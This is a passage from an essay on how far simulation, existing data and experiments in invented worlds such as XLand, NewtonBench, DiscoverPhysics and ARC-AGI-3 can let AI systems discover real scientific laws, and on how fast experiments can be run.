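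Imagined practice can't correct an error in the mental picture it relies on. Suppose a golfer always pictures the ball landing farther left than it really would. Imagining another swing won't reveal the bias, because the second imagined ball will land too far left as well. To correct it, the golfer has to hit a real ball and compare the result with the imagined one, whether or not we call the imagined swing an inference.

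A simulation can sometimes reveal what an experiment misses. SpaceX's ground test failed to show the leftover thrust. The relationship between air pressure and thrust was well known, so a calculation for a vacuum could have revealed it, given an accurate reading of the pressure inside the engine.

### How much existing data may still contain

The data-processing inequality limits a simulator to the information in its data, but the data may contain much more than anyone has noticed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* takes this idea to an extreme, suggesting that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame.

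Two frames of the falling apple are enough to calculate its speed, and a third shows that the speed is changing. But Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same fall to far more decimal places than a webcam can record. An ideal thinker could come up with both theories, but would need other evidence to find out which was right. Yudkowsky claims only that relativity would be under consideration, so his example is about how quickly a great mind could form hypotheses, and is compatible with the inequality.

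AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better example because it is a real system. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find in a laboratory. In 2020, AlphaFold's second version predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could determine them. It learned from the sequences of related proteins and from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about half a century. It did not simulate the folding atom by atom. AlphaFold shows that old data can contain a great deal of unused information, but also that somebody has to collect the data first.

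The blog post *Think Twice* (2013) points out that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials to build hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. In a study it describes, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes only 168 bits to specify. The post concludes that a more intelligent observer may need less information than we would expect.

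The balloons support this conclusion better than the portrait does, because the participants had seen Napoleon before and only had to pick him out from the faces they remembered. Choosing among 10,000 familiar faces takes about 13 bits, so 168 bits are more than enough. However intelligent they were, they could not have recognised a stranger from the same 42 pixels. A well-informed mind can infer a lot from a little new data because it draws on what it has already learned.

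Better algorithms can also get more out of the same recordings. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe Hallucinated Replay, a method in which a system trains its model both to match real observations and to recover from its own false predictions. In some environments, it succeeded where comparable methods tended to struggle with the same data. No one knows how far such improvements could go, and the limit surely varies by subject. The robot arm's recordings contained nothing more about $a$ and $b$, but a century of medical records may contain a lot that doctors haven't noticed about diseases.

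### How fast experiments can go

If an AI needs new data, it has to wait for experiments. Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism*, on The Technium, is mostly about this delay. He quotes a scenario in which a newly born superintelligence solves protein folding in a few hours, orders artificial proteins from online laboratories, and two days later has the parts for a nanotechnology factory. Kelly replies that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how a cell ages. Researchers need experiments on living things, and a cell's metabolism limits how fast those can run. He also says that without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new".

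A theory can be new and useful before an experiment confirms it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and their theory was useful long before a collider confirmed the particle in 2012, though nobody could be sure until then that it existed. Kelly's scenario has held up only partly. AlphaFold made large parts of the protein problem much faster without new experiments, but researchers still have to test what a new protein does in a living body.

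*Think Twice* replies to Kelly that a superintelligence could speed up experiments by running each one faster, using less material, running many at once and choosing better ones. The paper cites a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. It also argues that the usual pace of research is not fixed, since innovation was perhaps three or four times as fast during the Second World War. That estimate is admittedly subjective, and some of the paper's examples are doubtful, because radar was already in use before the war and the first jet aircraft flew days before it began. Still, money and organisation clearly affect how quickly experiments are done.

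Choosing better experiments can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,536 compounds kills a bacterium, and mixing compounds doesn't change their effects. Instead of testing each compound separately, a chemist could number them in binary, which takes 11 digits, and test 11 mixtures at the same time. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the corresponding digit of the right compound's number is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

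No chemist, however intelligent, could always identify one compound among 1,536 equally likely ones with only ten yes-or-no tests. Each test supplies at most one bit, and the identification takes $\log_2 1536 \approx 10.6$ bits. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might get from ten experiments what a lesser one gets from a thousand. The mixtures show that this is realistic for some problems, but the number of experiments can't fall to zero because each one supplies a limited number of bits.

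Parallel experiments don't help when each one depends on the result of the last. If a project needs $r$ rounds, and each takes a time $t_{\text{lab}}$ in the laboratory and $t_{\text{think}}$ for analysis and planning, the whole project takes

$$T = r\,(t_{\text{lab}} + t_{\text{think}}).$$

A research project with ten rounds, each taking six weeks in the laboratory and six weeks of thought, lasts 120 weeks. A machine that thinks instantly would cut this to 60 weeks. If the machine also plans so well that three rounds are enough, the project takes 18 weeks, and faster laboratory methods could shorten it further. But if each round is a five-year trial of a drug against ageing, three rounds still take 15 years.

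*Think Twice* proposes to get around the slowness of biology by building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. These might be useful for screening ideas, but someone has to check whether the fast network behaves like the cell, and if an effect takes years to appear in the cell, checking it takes years too. The post accepts that physical experiments will be needed to verify models, but expects a superintelligence to absorb each verified result quickly and then simulate its consequences very fast.

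Kelly and his critic therefore agree that experiments are necessary but disagree about how many are needed and how long they must take. Both vary greatly between subjects. A chemist with a robotic laboratory can get thousands of results in a day, and a programmer can get them in seconds. For a drug meant to add ten years to people's lives, researchers can look for early signs in the blood, but they can trust those signs only if earlier patients have lived long enough to show what the signs predict.

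## Practising discovery in invented worlds

The strongest reply to the problem of unknown facts is that a simulator doesn't have to contain the facts if practice in it teaches a system how to find them. This skill is useful because, although researchers can't speed up a five-year drug trial, they need fewer trials if they choose them well. Chemistry students learn this way when a teacher gives them a different unlabelled powder each week. The tests that identified last week's powder as baking soda still work on this week's, even though last week's answer is no help.

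### How training can reward experiments

Suppose a simulated room contains four balls of different colours. One pair turns into a prize when the balls touch, and each attempt leaves time to try only one of the six possible pairs. The program picks the winning pair at random for each new world, and the system gets six attempts per world.

A policy that ignores its earlier attempts wins one attempt in six on average, or one prize per world, whichever pairs it favours. A policy with a memory can try a new pair each time and then repeat the one that worked. In a sixth of the worlds it wins at once and collects six prizes, in another sixth it wins on the second attempt and collects five, and so on, for an average of

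$$\frac{6+5+4+3+2+1}{6} = 3.5$$

prizes per world. No pair wins more often than the others across worlds, so the only way to beat one prize is to experiment and remember the result. Training for reward will therefore favour experiments, just as it favoured nudging the box to test a table's friction.

As in domain randomisation, training maximises the policy's average reward across many simulators, but here the rules vary as well as quantities such as mass. The reward covers every attempt in a world. The policy keeps its memory between those attempts, and the memory is cleared before the next world.

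All of this is consistent with the information argument. Practice in the simulator can't reveal which pair wins in a real room, so the policy still has to find that out in the room. It brings a method from the simulator, along with expectations about the kind of rule to look for, such as that exactly one pair wins and that the rule won't change between attempts.

### DeepMind's agent in XLand

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried this on a large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, practised in XLand, a simulated 3D world with varied terrain and coloured objects. Under one possible rule, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they vanish and a purple cube appears. AdA always knew its goal, but the program could hide some or all of the rules. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA had one to six attempts at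 each task in training.

The team prepared 25 billion tasks, and the training program kept selecting those at the edge of AdA's ability. Afterwards the team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks without changing the network further. Its score rose with more attempts on over 80% of them. In early attempts it tried different combinations of objects, and once it found one that worked, it repeated the solution more efficiently.

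AdA improved about as quickly as human players on 30 further hand-designed tasks. Some of the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores. Variety in training also helped, as agents that practised on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents of the same size that practised on 200 million.

XLand is the clearest evidence that practice in invented worlds can cause a system to experiment, because AdA had no other training. But the new tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks. AdA failed one hand-made task that people could solve. It required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in XLand.

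### Altered laws of physics

Language models have already been trained on a great deal of physics, so researchers who want to test discovery have to change the laws. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 tasks with altered laws in 12 areas of physics. In a typical task, a model chooses two masses and a distance, receives the resulting force, and repeats this until it submits a formula. The researchers can check the formula against the law they wrote. This is an advantage over real research, where the correct answer isn't known in advance.

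Suppose gravity weakens as some unknown power $p$ of distance. A model can measure the force at a distance $r$ and again at $2r$, and calculate

$$p = \log_2 \frac{F(r)}{F(2r)}.$$

Under Newton's law of gravitation, force varies with distance as $1/r^p$ with $p=2$, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. If doubling the distance in an invented world cuts the force only by a factor of 2.83, then $p=1.5$ and Newton's law does not hold there.

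GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, recovered 72.9% of the laws overall, but only 29.9% in the hardest setting, where a complicated law was embedded in a larger system. Even a measurement noise level of 0.0001 reduced the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5-mini by 13 to 15%. If that level means one part in 10,000, it would shift the estimate of $p$ above by only about 0.0002, which a careful experimenter would hardly notice. The drop probably came from how the model handled imperfect data, not from a lack of information.

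*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond altered formulas, with some of its 22 worlds containing invisible particles, forces that change over time, or an extra dimension. A language model places test particles, observes how they move, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' paths. It passes if the predictions are accurate and another language model, using an expert-written rubric, scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

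Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds in a single attempt and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds, 21.7% in a single attempt and 36.4% within five. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Both models failed mostly on worlds with hidden structure, often because they had experimented too little. One model missed a force that varied with time because it had measured at too few moments.

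When a model succeeds once in five attempts, reinforcement learning has some successes to reward, so training would probably raise these scores. Wiemann and colleagues agree, but warn that a higher score on their benchmark wouldn't show that the skill carries over to science.

Some of the failures come from bad reasoning habits. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 243 attempts at NewtonBench by a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25.1% of them the model made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 15.7% it kept a belief despite recognising evidence against it. They added software that makes the model list its hypotheses, mark which observations support or contradict each one, and review the list before it answers. The share of attempts with this second problem fell to 9.5%, and the share of laws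 recovered rose from 46.6% to 60.9%.

The software did much less to make the model consider a wider range of ideas. The share of attempts in which the model explored too few fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Good record-keeping is fairly easy to add from outside the model, but thinking of the right hypothesis is harder, and it is the skill that practice in invented worlds would most need to teach.

### The unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3

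The model is told what to look for in NewtonBench and *DiscoverPhysics*, but not in the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes how an agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of available actions, such as moving in a direction or clicking on a square. The agent doesn't know what the shapes are, what the actions do, or how to complete a level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, presents the games as a test of whether an agent can set its own goals as well as learn how a world works.

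The score measures efficiency. According to *VISTA* (2026), an agent gets full credit for a level if it needs as many actions as a first-time human player, slightly more if it needs fewer, and only part of the credit if it needs more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. A system could therefore finish every level and still score badly if it used too many actions.

People can solve all the games. The AI scores below come from the April revision of the foundation's paper and from two of the foundation's later posts, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

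| Date in 2026 | Best result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model, which supplies its tools and controls what it remembers of earlier moves. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models, so the foundation uses its result, 62.7%, for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both results come from the same model on the same day, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% does not reflect progress over time.

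The difference is still informative. A model that loses track of what a button did has to press it again, and each wasted action lowers the score, so better memory management could plausibly explain much of the gap. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, whose software also improved discovery without changing the model. The higher figure is a better guide to what a complete system can do, while the lower one is better for comparing models.

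The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months shows that AI systems can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by trying things out. We can't tell from the rise alone how they acquired the skill. OpenAI might have trained Astra on thousands of other invented games, or Astra might have learned the skill through long practice at programming, where a model also has to form a guess, test it and try again.

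### Worlds that set no task

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent isn't told the goals, but it can see when it has completed a level. Scientists often lack even that signal. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. They had altered one law of physics in 14 of the 15 scenes without telling the models. A run counted as a discovery only if the model stated the law correctly in its final report and its own experiments supported everything in the report.

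GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. In one scene, a force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for a while. While holding the blue ball, Astra noticed the red one starting to move. It dropped its plan to test collisions and measured the delay, which led it to the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but carried on with its plan.

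Astra also designed some good experiments. In another scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might be swapping colours, or each might be flipping to the other colour. Further collisions between red and blue couldn't distinguish these explanations, so Astra knocked two red balls together. If the balls were flipping, both would have turned blue, but both stayed red.

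Astra's lead depends heavily on the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5's reports gave the correct law in 7 runs and Astra's in 8, but the judge found that none of Claude's reports had enough experimental support, while almost all of Astra's did. Claude's reports may have claimed too much, or the judge may have favoured reports in a familiar style. The low overall success rate is more reliable, since no model identified the law in more than a fifth of its runs.

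Astra's difficulty was only partly in noticing that there was something to find. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6% (12 of 42). Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns made no real difference, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. When it could not build its own measuring devices, it made only two discoveries.

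Models also reported laws that didn't exist. In the one scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for false or unsupported claims. One model inferred that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

### Rules that nobody thought to vary

An invented world can only contain the kinds of rule its designers thought of. Suppose a system has practised in a million rooms where a pair of balls wins the prize, and then enters a real room where three balls have to touch. If it has learned the odds in its training worlds perfectly, it gives this rule $h$ a probability of zero. By Bayes' theorem, its probability after seeing data $D$ is

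$$P(h\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)},$$

which is still zero, however well $h$ would explain the data. After six failures the system has run out of pairs and has nothing left to try.

Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for situations in which people can't assign odds because they can't list the possibilities. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) argues that games stopped being useful for studying general intelligence because they lack this kind of uncertainty. It proposes games whose rules, rewards and available moves can change abruptly at any point. For example, rooks might start moving like bishops in the middle of a chess game.

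They distinguish near changes from far ones. For a system that has learned standard chess, a random starting position or new pieces would be a near change, which varied practice could cover. Switching to poker or backgammon after seeing only five to ten demonstration games would be a far change. In their view, more variety in training helps with near changes but not with far ones, which require abstract ideas that the system can apply to something unrelated.

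Samothrakis and colleagues haven't run this test. Their evidence is a small demonstration in which two standard learning methods fit a curve well where they have data and badly across a wide gap in the data. This is a weakness of such methods, but it is weak evidence about today's language models, which are trained on text about poker, backgammon and thousands of other things. A language model that had tried all six pairs might well go on to try three balls. ARC-AGI-3 is also a partial counterexample, since its games are unfamiliar and later levels add new objects and constraints.

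Those games are only a partial guide to science, because people designed them for other people to solve in one sitting. The worlds with hidden particles or extra dimensions are probably a better guide, and the best models mostly failed in them. Human scientists have no list of all possible laws either. Physicists discovered quantum mechanics, which nobody was looking for in 1890, by following up measurements that existing theories couldn't explain. A system might learn that habit in invented worlds even if none of them resembles the real one, but nobody has yet shown this by training one copy of a model in such worlds and comparing it on real research with a copy that lacks that training.

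### From invented worlds to laboratories

A failed attempt in XLand takes less than a minute of simulated time, after which the world resets, whereas a failed experiment on living cells can take weeks and use up the sample. A policy trained in worlds like XLand may therefore learn to run far too many experiments. Designers can correct for this by subtracting a penalty $c$ for each of $n$ experiments, so that a reward of $R$ becomes $R - cn$. ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra actions, which has a similar effect. Preparing a system for faulty instruments and contaminated samples is harder, because the worlds described here contain at most simple random noise.

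Choosing experiments better could let a laboratory run fewer of them, and so spend less time on the waiting that Kevin Kelly wrote about. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) counted the experiments that two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, used on NewtonBench. In its method, the model proposes several laws and a program then chooses measurements on which those laws disagree. On tasks of medium difficulty, the smaller model needed an average of 8.6 measurements instead of 22.5, and it recovered more of the laws.

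Choosing measurements cleverly accounts for little of this saving. When the program picked measurements at random, the smaller model needed 9.0 measurements and recovered 9 laws in 24 attempts, compared with 10 laws when the choices were clever. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with random choices, recovering 11 laws instead of 10. Mandve and Fernando's method also limited each batch to four measurements and supplied automatic calculations, while the ordinary agents could ask for much larger batches and mostly collected data they didn't need.

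Wiemann and colleagues made the same comparison in their stranger worlds and got a different result. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they had chosen than with random ones, while weaker, freely available models did about equally well with either. This is probably because a force that changes over time shows up only in measurements taken at the right moments, whereas almost any spread of measurements will reveal a simple formula. Choosing experiments well therefore matters more in complicated worlds, provided the model is good enough to do it.

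Invented worlds are still simulations. The number of experiments a laboratory's AI has run measures the AI's speed. To measure its judgement, the laboratory has to compare the AI's choices with random or human ones on the same problem.

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King, Whelan and colleagues used a robot to grow yeast with missing genes and work out what each gene does. Its program chose experiments about as well as people did, and reached its conclusions at a hundredth of the cost of choosing experiments at random and a third of the cost of always choosing the cheapest one. But biologists already understood the part of the yeast's metabolism that the robot was studying, so the right answer was always among the hypotheses its program could express.
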